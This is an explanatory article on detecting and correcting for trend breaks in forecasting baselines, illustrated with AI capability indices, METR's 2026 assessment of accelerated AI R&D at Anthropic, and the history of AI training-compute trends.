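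The best hinge fitted to the records up to the end of 2024 bends in March 2022 and shows growth slowing, because the four early records came so close together that the two years after them looked like the change. The evidence for this slowdown is negligible, with an AIC of 33.1 compared with 33.6 for the straight line, but the hinge still shows a change in the wrong direction eight months after the estimated speed-up. A hinge with faster growth after the bend first gets a lower AIC than the straight line on 16 April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 set a record, and the difference is then little more than one point. The delay in detecting the speed-up would therefore have been at least a year, and these scores make the method look better than it would have in real time, since Epoch AI estimated them with the help of models that came out later.

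The delay was much shorter in an experiment with synthetic data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by Epoch AI and researchers from Google DeepMind, presents the method of combining benchmarks behind the ECI. One proposed use is to detect whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. In the synthetic data, the method reliably detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. Epoch AI notes in its summary that the simulated series had a single, sudden breakpoint, and that real accelerations might be more continuous. The summary doesn't give the amount of noise or the number of new models a month, both of which strongly affect the delay.

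A rough formula shows how heavily. Suppose the forecaster knows the old trend exactly, growth rises by d points a year, and r new results arrive each year with independent errors of standard deviation s. The estimated change in growth reaches three times its own standard error after about

t = [27s² / (r·d²)]^(1/3) years

For the ECI, d is 7.1, and models set a new record about 7 times a year after the break. The records scatter around Epoch AI's hinge by about 3 points, which gives a detection delay of 11 months. They scatter around the later line for reasoning models by only about 1.2 points, which gives a delay of 6 months. To detect the change in three months, the forecaster would need about 50 results a year with the smaller scatter, or about 300 with the larger.

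A real forecaster doesn't know the old trend exactly, so she would wait longer than the formula suggests. She could shorten the delay by using every new model instead of only the record-setters, but most new models are smaller or cheaper, and their scores reflect what developers choose to release as well as the pace of progress. Two or three months is best read as the delay when data are plentiful and the change is abrupt.

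### Has the trend changed again in 2026?

Epoch AI's straight line for reasoning models, with data accessed on 1 September 2026, rises by 14 points a year. The four 2026 records in those data lie between 0.9 points below the line and 1.6 points above it. Epoch AI didn't test for another break, but its published scores allow such a test. For the 13 record-setting reasoning models, the best-fitting line with one bend changes slope in about October or November 2025. With the bend on 7 October, growth rises from 12.5 to 17.0 points a year. The bent line's AIC is 0.4 points lower than the straight line's, but its BIC is 0.7 points higher, so the data only hint at another break.

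The measured rate also depends on when the analyst measures it. From 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026, the record rose at 15 points a year. No other model in the data beat the June record, so the rate from December to 1 September is only 10 points a year. This drop doesn't necessarily mean the trend changed, because the measured rate always falls between one record and the next.

One unusually good model can make a trend seem to have accelerated when it hasn't. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored so well that some observers suspected an acceleration. A comment on the LessWrong post *over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's later results for Claude Opus 4.7 on the AECI, the company's version of the ECI. A line through eight earlier models rose by 13.6 points a year, and Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above it, within the error bars. Benjamin Todd's *Are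 the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* was also cautious about the spring's results and named indicators to follow over the next three to six months.

By November the evidence for a change at Anthropic was stronger. METR worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published its assessment on 5 November. It estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted from the assessment in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's overall judgement is less precise. It puts progress on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but adds that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it, according to passages reproduced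 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi.

METR had data that no outside forecaster could have used. Anthropic's document on its model Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. Three of these finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. The unreleased models may be one reason why growth in the public ECI record rose much less at around the same date, by a factor of about 1.4. Another is that the ECI record covers every developer, so a speed-up at one company needn't raise overall growth by the same proportion.

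Detecting a change in a trend doesn't show what caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but calls that share very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

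The size of the speed-up is uncertain for the same reasons as Epoch AI's estimate for 2024. METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make any later rate look high by comparison. The AECI also consists of tasks that are easy to check, where progress may be faster than elsewhere. Thomas writes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate can fall outside the published interval, depending on the method.

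Outsiders can't settle these doubts by refitting the data, as they can with the ECI. Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and thezvi quotes METR as saying that the public version lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. He also writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promises an analysis by Anthropic within weeks.

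## How can a baseline be corrected after a change?

Every correction to a trailing average after a break trades bias against noise. Keeping the values from before the break makes the average steady but biased, while dropping them removes the bias but leaves so few values that the average is noisy.

Suppose the mean of a series has shifted by d, and independent noise with variance s² has stayed the same. The window contains n₀ old values and n₁ new ones. As an estimate of the new mean, the average of the new values alone has an expected squared error of s²/n₁. The average of all the values has less noise, but the old values pull it away from the new mean, so its expected squared error is

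s²/(n₀ + n₁) + [n₀d/(n₀ + n₁)]²

This is smaller than s²/n₁ when n₀d²/(n₀ + n₁) < s²/n₁. Keeping the old data therefore helps only if

d²/s² < 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

If monthly counts have a variance of 20, the shift is 2 and there are 12 old months, the left side is 0.2. The right side is 1.08 after one new month, 0.208 after eight and 0.194 after nine, so dropping the old data lowers the expected squared error from the ninth new month onward. The choice makes little difference around then, as the expected squared error after nine months is 2.26 with the old data and 2.22 without it. After one month, it is 4.9 with the old data and 20 without it.

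With a shift of 8, the left side is 3.2 and the forecaster should drop the old data at once, if she knows the shift happened. She can't know that from a single new month, because the gap between that month and the old average has a standard error of 4.7, so even a gap of 8 is only 1.7 standard errors.

In the inequality, s²(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) is the squared standard error of the gap between the old and new averages, so dropping the old data improves the baseline once the true shift is larger than that standard error. A conventional 5% test would detect a shift of exactly that size only about 17% of the time, so a forecaster who waits for statistical significance will often wait too long.

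She can also keep only some of the old data. After nine new months, the best choice in the example is to keep the latest three or four old months, which lowers the expected squared error to 1.92. If the shift is smaller than the standard deviation of the noise (4.5 here), keeping at least one old month always helps, because the right side of the inequality exceeds 1 when n₀ = 1.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, prove similar results for regression models. The best share of old data is higher when the break is small, when few new values have arrived, or when the noise increased at the break, since the old values are then more precise. If only the noise has increased, the forecaster should use the whole history for the central forecast but only the new noise level for the prediction interval. For models where each value depends on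 the previous one, *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* adds that the best window also depends on the direction of the break.

### Letting the data choose the window

In practice the forecaster knows neither the size of the break nor its date. One option is to estimate the date and use only later data. In *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window*, Pesaran and Timmermann reverse the cumulative-sum test, running it back from the newest value to look for the latest break. Their 2006 paper also proposes cross-validation. The forecaster sets aside the most recent values, forecasts each one from windows with different starting dates, and keeps the starting date with the lowest average squared error. This method doesn't need a break date, but it can work only if some of the values set aside come from after the break.

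If the mean drifts steadily instead of jumping, a good window has to balance lag against noise. For a mean that rises by b each period, the average of R values has an expected squared error of

s²/R + b²(R + 1)²/4

With a variance of 20, the best window is five months if the monthly count rises by 0.5 a month, and about 16 months if it rises by 0.1.

Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, estimate this balance from the data. They first test whether the model's coefficients have changed, and use the full history if they find no change. Otherwise they fit coefficients that change linearly over a long trial window and take their values at the latest date. They then choose the shorter window whose ordinary forecast is closest to the forecast from those values. In tests on US data, the method tended to improve forecasts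 of output growth more than those of inflation, whose coefficients were less likely to have changed.

*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) extends the method to forecasts based on a few common movements in a large set of indicators. The table gives results from 1,000 simulations per setting, with 100 periods and 100 indicators. Each figure is the root mean square error divided by that of a forecast from the full history, and each range covers two types of noise. For the last column, the window was picked using the true coefficients, which a real forecaster wouldn't know.

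| What changed | Window chosen from the data | Window chosen with the true coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.02–1.04 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Sudden break halfway | 0.46–0.47 | 0.43–0.44 |
| Gradual change | 0.57–0.58 | 0.56–0.57 |

Choosing a window therefore raises the error by 2–4% when nothing has changed and roughly halves it when something has. With 500 periods, the increase disappears. But the simulated breaks are very large. In the sudden break, the constant rises from 1 to 5 and the slope triples, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The comparison also favors choosing a window, because a forecaster who suspected a break that large would be unlikely to use the full history.

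Li and colleagues' method looks for the longest window that is still consistent with recent data. It rejects a candidate window if its estimate fits the data in any shorter window much worse than the shorter window's own estimate does. To set the cutoff for "much worse", the method resamples the shorter window hundreds of times, re-estimates each time, and takes the 90th percentile of the extra loss.

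One simulation used 2,000 values with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean that jumped from 1 to 2 halfway through. Over 1,500 forecasts, the total squared error beyond the unavoidable noise was 18 for the adaptive window, 86 for a fixed window of 250 values and 502 for the full history. The adaptive estimates had about eight times the variance of the 250-value average, but far less bias. When the mean drifted at random instead, the fixed window was sometimes better. In two such simulations of value at risk (here, the level that 95% of outcomes should stay below), the fixed window's excess loss was 4.9 and 2.7, compared with 5.4 and 3.2 for the adaptive window.

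The adaptive window also did well on daily losses of the S&P 500 share index from the end of 2006 to October 2025. Its average score was 2.26, compared with 2.36 for a 250-day window and 2.44 for the full history (lower is better).

These methods need much more data than most AI series provide. The S&P 500 series contains about 5,000 trading days, and Djogbenou's shortest simulated series has 100 periods. Epoch AI used 17 record-setting models to search for a bend in the ECI. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest that a window should contain at least two or three times as many values as the model has coefficients, and cross-validation needs additional values to test on. With 17 values, a window could easily perform best by chance.

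### Averaging over windows and weighting by age

A forecaster who can't identify the best window can average the forecasts from several, which Pesaran and Timmermann compare to spreading risk. They weight the forecasts equally or give more weight to those from windows with smaller recent errors. They expect averaging to work better when breaks are fairly small, and a single window to work better when breaks are large and clear.

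The table shows why for the monthly counts, again with a variance of 20. It gives the expected squared error of the estimated mean three months after a shift.

| Window | No shift | Shift of 2 | Shift of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 6 months | 3.3 | 4.3 | 19.3 |
| 12 months | 1.7 | 3.9 | 37.7 |
| 24 months | 0.8 | 3.9 | 49.8 |
| Average of all four | 1.9 | 3.1 | 20.0 |

For the small shift, the average of the four windows does better than any one of them. For the large shift, it is three times as bad as the three-month window but much better than the two longest. The average gives recent values more weight. Each of the last three months gets about 16% of the weight because it belongs to all four windows, while a month that belongs only to the longest window gets 1%.

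Exponential weights do the same thing more smoothly, at a rate the forecaster sets with α. Without a shift, the variance of the estimate is s²·α/(2 − α), which is 2.2 for α = 0.2 and 6.7 for α = 0.5. Raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore shortens the lag but triples the variance.

If she has a break date and a rough idea of the size of the shift, she can calculate a weight for the old data as a whole. The best weight on the old average is

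(s²/n₁) / (s²/n₁ + s²/n₀ + d²)

The formula uses the shift d only as d², so applying it doesn't require knowing the shift's direction. In the example with a shift of 2, the old average should get 28% of the weight after nine new months. The expected squared error is then 1.60, which is lower than any choice of which months to keep would give.

In 1967, Trigg and Leach proposed setting α equal to the size of the tracking signal, so that the forecast adapts faster after a run of misses in the same direction and more slowly once the misses balance out. However, the one-off miss of 40 in the earlier example would raise α to 0.71, and the next forecast would move 28 of the 40 points towards a value that may never recur.

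### Following a new trend

Averages of levels trail behind a growing series however the forecaster weights them. Charles Holt's method from 1957 avoids this by smoothing the slope B as well as the level L:

L(t) = α·y(t) + (1 − α)·[L(t−1) + B(t−1)]

B(t) = β·[L(t) − L(t−1)] + (1 − β)·B(t−1)

F(t+h) = L(t) + h·B(t)

The constant β determines how quickly the slope responds. After a lasting change in slope, L and B eventually catch up and the lag disappears. But the forecast multiplies any error in B by h, so a slope that is wrong by one count a month puts a 12-month forecast off by 12 counts.

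The damped version, which Gardner and McKenzie introduced in 1985, assumes that growth will fade. It multiplies the slope by φ, a number below 1, for each period ahead:

F(t+h) = L(t) + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)·B(t)

It also uses φ·B(t−1) in place of B(t−1) in the two updating formulas. The ECI has recently grown by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the undamped forecast rises by 42 points in three years, and the damped one, with φ at 0.9 a year, rises by 34. If growth stays at 14 points a year, the damped forecast is 8 points too low. If growth suddenly halves, the damped forecast is 13 points too high and the undamped one is 21 points too high. Damping therefore reduces how far the forecast overshoots when growth slows, but makes it too low when growth continues at the same rate.

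If she knows when the slope changed, she can add a hinge term to an ordinary trend line:

y(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T) + noise

A hinged trend line rises by b per period up to date T and by b + c afterwards. One model of AI incident counts has a hinge in 2021. Because the two parts must meet at T, the old data help to fix the new line's starting point. Suppose the forecaster knows the old line exactly, has six new months of data, and the variance is again 20. The standard error of the new slope is then 0.47 counts a month, compared with 1.07 for a separate line through the six new values. Even so, if she extends the line another 12 months, the slope error alone gives the forecast a standard error of 8.4 counts. If the series jumped at T, the model needs a separate term for the jump.

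### Correcting for recent misses

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry studied a correction that leaves the model alone and adds its latest miss to the next forecast:

corrected F(t+1) = F(t+1) + [y(t) − F(t)]

An intercept correction adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. If the baseline predicted 20 and the actual count was 28, the next forecast becomes 28. After a level shift, this removes the bias immediately, but it also carries the noise in the latest value into the next forecast.

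If a baseline equals the old mean exactly, the expected squared error of an uncorrected forecast is s² + d², where s² is the variance and d is the shift in the mean. Adding the latest miss to the forecast makes the expected squared error 2s², whatever the size of the shift. With a variance of 20, this correction doubles the error from 20 to 40 if nothing has changed. It also raises the error from 24 to 40 for a shift of 2, but lowers it from 84 to 40 for a shift of 8. Using the average of the last four misses instead reduces the corrected error to 25, provided that all four came after the shift. Until then, the average still includes older misses, and part of the bias remains.

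Differencing also makes forecasts less sensitive to breaks. The forecaster models the change from one period to the next and adds the expected change to the latest value. A level shift then spoils one forecast, and the next starts from the new level. After a change in slope, differencing once isn't enough, because the old average change is now wrong. She can difference again, which means assuming that the latest change will repeat:

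F(t+1) = y(t) + [y(t) − y(t−1)]

This adapts to the new slope within two periods. But if each value has independent noise, the expected squared error is 2s² for the first method and 6s² for the second. In the example, these errors are 40 and 120, compared with 20 for a correct trend line. The second method is better only if the slope has changed by more than twice the standard deviation of the noise, or about 9 counts a month. Differencing adds much less error when the series accumulates random changes, because the latest value is then the natural starting point.

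### Using outside information

All these corrections require waiting for new values, but knowing what caused a change can shorten the wait. A change in measurement is the easiest case. METR re-estimated 14 models on its new tasks, and the average difference between the logarithms of their new and old results estimates the size of the shift. A forecaster could keep all the old results by adding this average to their logarithms, though the conversion would be less reliable for models with much longer or shorter horizons than those 14.

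A known cause can also determine how far back the window should go. Pesaran and Smith recount that in 2023 a parliamentary committee asked Huw Pill, the Bank of England's chief economist, why the 300-year-old Bank judged inflation risks from only the last 30 years. Pill answered that Britain had targeted inflation during that period but not in the earlier years of high inflation. That was a sensible reason, but a window that matches the present in one respect may not match it in others, and the three decades before 2019 contained no shock on the scale of the pandemic or Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

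Outside information can also make a forecast worse. The Bank's inflation forecast was far too low in February 2022 and too high in August. The August forecast included a rise in energy prices but not the government's response to it. Adjusting a baseline for a new AI regulation or a chip shortage carries a similar risk, because companies may react in ways that offset part of the effect.

A leading indicator is a series that tends to move before the one the forecaster wants to predict. She estimates the link from past data,

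F(t+h) = a + b·x(t)

where x is the indicator. Inoue and colleagues found that the number of building permits helped to predict US output growth at long horizons when their method chose the windows. They suggest that this is because buildings take a long time to complete. For AI compute, chip orders could play a similar role, since developers must buy chips before they can train models on them. But the link can break too. Stock and Watson's work on economic forecasting, which Inoue and colleagues cite, found that a predictor that works in one period may fail in the next. In Djogbenou's simulated breaks, the coefficients linking indicators to the forecast change along with everything else, so a forecaster who uses an indicator still needs to choose a window.

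### Giving both regimes a probability

Instead of deciding whether the series has changed, the forecaster can make a forecast for each regime and weight them by probability. If p is the probability that the new regime has begun, then

F = (1 − p)·(old mean) + p·(new mean)

The Bayesian changepoint method provides p. In the earlier example, where the only possible change was a rise in the average from 20 to 28, the forecasts after the five monthly counts would be 20.5, 23.8, 24.1, 27.2 and 27.8. The forecast moves gradually, and there is no threshold at which the forecaster has to drop her old data.

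Outside information can change the starting probability. Suppose a new rule requires companies to report incidents from the first of those months, and the forecaster thinks the rule has a 50% chance of raising the average to 28. With the same counts, her probability that the average has risen reaches 97% after two months instead of five. If the rule has no effect and the counts stay at 20, her forecasts are too high by 4 in the first month, about 1.8 in the second and 0.6 in the third. These errors are small only because the two possible averages are far enough apart for her to tell quickly from the counts which is right.

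The method's main weakness is that she must describe the new regime in advance. If the average rises to 40, the forecast will stop at 28, however close p gets to 1. She can add further regimes or a range of possible new means, but the more possibilities she includes, the more data she needs to tell them apart.

### When a wider interval is better

Any fast correction can treat an outlier as a lasting change. Suppose a count has been steady at 20 and then comes in at 40. The table shows the next forecast under several methods and how far off it is if the count returns to 20 or stays at 40. The example leaves out noise and uses α = β = 0.5 for Holt's method.

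| Method | Next forecast | Miss if the count returns to 20 | Miss if it stays at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month average | 21.7 | 1.7 too high | 18.3 too low |
| Exponential weights, α = 0.2 | 24 | 4 too high | 16 too low |
| Exponential weights, α = 0.5 | 30 | 10 too high | 10 too low |
| Holt's trend | 35 | 15 too high | 5 too low |
| Full intercept correction | 40 | 20 too high | 0 |

Holt's method does even worse at longer horizons because it treats part of the spike as growth. Its forecast for six months ahead is 60, three times the usual count. The damped version, with φ = 0.8, forecasts 45.

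Li and colleagues' S&P 500 results show the same trade-off. An earlier adaptive method had the best scores in both the 2008 crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, but its risk forecasts spiked more sharply than those of their own method, which they interpret as overreaction to passing shocks. Over the whole period, the earlier method scored worse than theirs (2.31 compared with 2.26, where lower is better). During the 2025 US tariff episode, a fixed 750-day window slightly outperformed both.

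After a single count of 40, the forecaster can't tell which regime she is in, whatever α she chooses. If she thinks the two are equally likely, her central forecast is 30, but the usual interval around it is too narrow. With a variance of 20, that interval runs from about 23 to 37 and would contain the next count only 28% of the time. An interval that allows for both regimes runs from 14 to 46 and has the intended 90% coverage. The central forecast is also misleading, since the next count has only a 13% chance of falling within 5 of it. She would do better to present two scenarios, one near 20 and one near 40.

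A range that wide isn't very useful for planning, but she may not need it for long. If the next count is also close to 40, she can move the forecast and narrow the interval again. With a shift of only 8, the two regimes overlap much more, and she may have to keep the wider interval for several months.

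## How wrong have trend baselines been for AI compute?

The best-known growth rate for AI compute comes from OpenAI's blog post *AI and compute* (2018), which reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In about five years, that compute grew more than 300,000-fold, from AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go.

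A baseline that starts at AlphaGo Zero's compute and doubles every 3.4 months is about 5,700 times too high for GPT-4. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, and OpenAI released GPT-4 65 months later, in March 2023. Over that period the baseline doubles 19.1 times, growing about 570,000-fold. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, puts AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10^23 operations, so the baseline for March 2023 is 1.1 × 10^29. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25. Compute actually grew about a hundredfold between the two systems, doubling roughly every ten months.

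OpenAI never made this forecast. In its post, OpenAI wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, but that no one can tell from past trends how long it will last. Two months later, Carey (2018) warned in a guest post for AI Impacts that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable.

Small differences in the growth rate change the baseline a lot over 65 months. OpenAI also described the trend as roughly tenfold growth a year, while a 3.4-month doubling time equals 11.5-fold growth. At tenfold growth, the baseline is 2,600 times too high instead of 5,700. The compute estimates are also uncertain, since OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three. But even if AlexNet's true figure was three times higher and AlphaGo Zero's three times lower, the same calculation would still give a baseline about 200 times too high.

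### The starting point

Much of the overshoot comes from starting at AlphaGo Zero, which was far above the trend line. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used a line with the same 3.4-month doubling time. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, that line was at about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, more than five times what GPT-3 used. Extended to March 2023, it reaches 1.6 × 10^27, or 80 times GPT-4's figure. AlphaGo Zero used about 70 times as much compute as the line gave for October 2017, which accounts for the rest of the overshoot.

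AlphaGo Zero's distance above the trend line also made the end of the trend harder to see. Lyzhov counted about ten doublings in the compute used for the largest run between 2015 and 2018, and less than one between 2018 and 2021. Yet Lohn and Musser wrote that the 3.4-month trend had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3. Both descriptions fit the same runs because the line took 21 months to reach AlphaGo Zero's level. Even if nobody had trained a larger system, the record would have stayed above the line until mid-2019.

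Lohn and Musser extended the trend line to see how long it could last. At the cloud prices of the time, a training run on the line would have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021 and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar had doubled every two years, the cost would still have passed GDP by May 2027. They concluded that the trend had to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already.

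Although nobody believed the baseline's absurd result, it was useful because it set a latest date for the trend to change. It couldn't give the growth rate that would follow. Training costs kept rising, but much more slowly than the baseline projected. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at around $500 million, roughly what the baseline projected for the end of 2021.

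### One trend or two?

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's earlier trend. From 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the rate at which computer chips were improving. After 2010, the doubling time for most systems fell to 5.7 months. A separate group of very large systems appeared in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, and their training compute doubled every 9.9 months.

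The boundary between ordinary and large systems is partly a matter of judgement. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large systems by eye, then found a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection. They say they aren't confident in the distinction and that the slower growth among the largest systems might be noise. That group had only 16 systems, and the 95% interval for its doubling time runs from 7.7 to 17.1 months.

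When they restricted their data to the years OpenAI had studied, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, almost the same as OpenAI's. The slower growth in the longer series could mean that a single trend slowed after 2017, but they prefer the explanation that OpenAI had mixed two trends, so that the jump to much larger compute budgets looked like faster growth.

A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI's growth rate was too high because it averaged over a one-time upward jump, which inflates any average growth rate. The large systems were an estimated 100 to 1,000 times above the older trend. If a hundredfold jump accounts for part of OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase, the remaining growth is 3,000-fold over 61 months, or a doubling every 5.3 months. That is close to the doubling time of 5.7 months for ordinary systems.

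But a forecast with a corrected growth rate can still start from the wrong point. The table shows how far a forecast of GPT-4's compute would have missed with each doubling time, starting from either AlphaGo Zero or GPT-3 (about 3 × 10^23 operations).

| Doubling time | Data behind the rate | Starting from AlphaGo Zero | Starting from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | OpenAI's selection, 2012–2018 | 5,700 times too high | 14 times too high |
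| 5.7 months | Ordinary systems, 2010–2022 | 27 times too high | About right |
| 9.9 months | Large systems, 2015–2022 | About right | 6 times too low |

The two slower rates use data up to 2022, so nobody could have applied them in 2017. But a year before GPT-4 came out, a forecaster could have used them to project its compute from GPT-3's. She would have had a reason to choose the estimated doubling time of 9.9 months for the largest systems, because GPT-3 was one of them, but the rate for ordinary systems gives a much better forecast.

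A doubling time of 5.7 months would also have worked for longer. Extrapolating from GPT-3's compute at that rate gives 5 × 10^26 operations by July 2025, which matches the estimate for Grok 4. The more cautious baseline, a doubling time of 9.9 months, gives a forecast about 23 times too low, whereas an earlier forecast was several thousand times too high.

A 2022 projection by Epoch AI was also too low. It started from the six-month doubling time and assumed that growth would gradually fall back to a doubling about every 20 months. For the largest run of 2025, it gave 8 × 10^25 operations, with a range from 2 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. Training Grok 4 took six times the central figure and more than three times the top of the range. Epoch AI had presented the numbers as what past trends would imply, not as its best guess. The range allowed for uncertainty about the growth rate and about when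 growth would slow, but not for individual runs that land well above the trend.

### How the choice of models changes the rate

In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates and recommended a baseline of fourfold to fivefold growth a year. The table shows the separate estimates behind that range, with OpenAI's for comparison. A doubling time of m months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/m) a year.

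| Models | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's selection | 2012–2018 | 11.5 times |
| All notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1 times |
| Ten largest at the time | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3 times |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2 times |
| Ten largest, with those systems | 2018–May 2024 | 3.3 times |
| Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5 times |
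| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0 times |

Language models show the effect of the start date most clearly. In 2017 they used little compute compared with the largest AI systems, so part of their growth over the next three years was catching up. That ended around the release of GPT-3, and their compute then grew at about the general rate. A mid-2020 forecast for the largest language models based on the previous three years would have projected the catch-up growth forward just after it ended.

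AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used so much compute so early that including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. Epoch AI leaves them out as untypical of modern machine learning, because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. That choice is reasonable, but it has a large effect on forecasts. Over five years, assuming 4.2-fold annual growth instead of 3.3-fold more than triples the forecast.

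The exact number of large models included affects the growth estimate less than the kind of system and the start date do. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found no significant difference in growth between the top 5, 10 and 15 models.

Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth in training compute slowed for the ten largest models. Its best estimate of when this happened is January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. OpenAI published its growth rate in May 2018, so it may have measured the fast growth just as it ended. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that developers could scale up quickly at first because early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, but that they needed large, dedicated clusters beyond about 10^22 operations. OpenAI's description of the early years fits this explanation. Until 2014, most of the results it tracked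 used one to eight graphics chips, and by 2016 the largest used 10 to 100.

A shorter window would have excluded the old trend, but the estimate would have been much less precise. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimates annual growth of 4.4 times, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8. The bottom of that interval is close to the pace before 2010, and the top is faster than OpenAI's rate.

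Epoch AI checked its recommended growth rates by projecting forward from GPT-3's training compute. Fourfold growth a year gives about 1 × 10^25 operations for March 2023 and fivefold gives 3 × 10^25, on either side of GPT-4's 2 × 10^25. For December 2023, the two rates give 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25, compared with 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI estimated the rates from data that included both models, so these close matches aren't a backtest.

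A fairer test uses only models released before GPT-3. Up to June 2020, compute had grown 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the ten largest. Starting from GPT-3, the slower rate gives a forecast for GPT-4 that is 2.6 times too low, and the faster rate gives one that is 3.3 times too high. For Gemini Ultra, the forecasts are 2.7 times too low and 5.5 times too high. Epoch AI calls such a projection reasonably consistent with what happened. These errors are far smaller than several thousandfold, but a forecaster would still have had to plan for a range whose top was 15 times its bottom by the end of 2023.

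Newer data haven't changed the central estimate much. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that compute for the top five language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put growth for notable models since 2010 at 4.4 times a year, as of September 2025.

### GPT-5 and the flagship series

A baseline that correctly predicts the compute of the largest training run can be badly wrong about the compute used to train the best model. Before GPT-5, each whole-numbered GPT model had used about 100 times as much training compute as its predecessor. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have used about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5,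 which OpenAI had released earlier that year.

Epoch AI attributes this to a change in how developers train models. They first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training) and then refine its behaviour (post-training). Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use far more compute in post-training to improve a model's reasoning. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance.

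If a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, the new methods could cut the pre-training cost to about $20 million with the same performance and post-training cost. OpenAI could instead have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have required too much time and too many experiments while competitors were catching up.

The two series had moved far apart by then. Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Growth of five times a year would have meant a 56-fold increase over that period. Applying that rate to the best models would have given forecasts at least 19 times too high for most of them, even though it fit the largest runs fairly well. Some of those runs, such as the one for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, produced models that weren't clearly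 better than their competitors.

Averaging the growth of flagship models doesn't solve the problem either. If the forecaster includes GPT-5, her average falls because OpenAI changed its training method, and it will be too low if developers return to larger runs. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training was growing too quickly to remain a small part of the total for much more than a year. It also named reasons this might not happen, including shortages of good training data and of tasks for post-training.

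The definition of training compute adds to the difficulty. Epoch AI's figures cover only the final training run. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, it isn't clear whether the large model's compute should count towards the small one's. The total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. Final-run compute can fall while total compute rises, so a forecaster needs to decide which one to forecast before choosing a window.

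### When the latest values are missing

Many compute figures are estimates, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, and Sevilla and colleagues expect most of theirs to be accurate within a factor of about two. An error of that size in the last value would make true growth of five times a year look like 4.4 or 5.7 times a year over a five-year window, and 2.5 or 10 times over a one-year window.

Missing values are a bigger problem than inaccurate ones. In July 2026, a year after its release, Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the record had grown fivefold in that year, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27. The known record alone doesn't show whether growth had slowed or somebody had trained a larger model without publishing enough information for an estimate.

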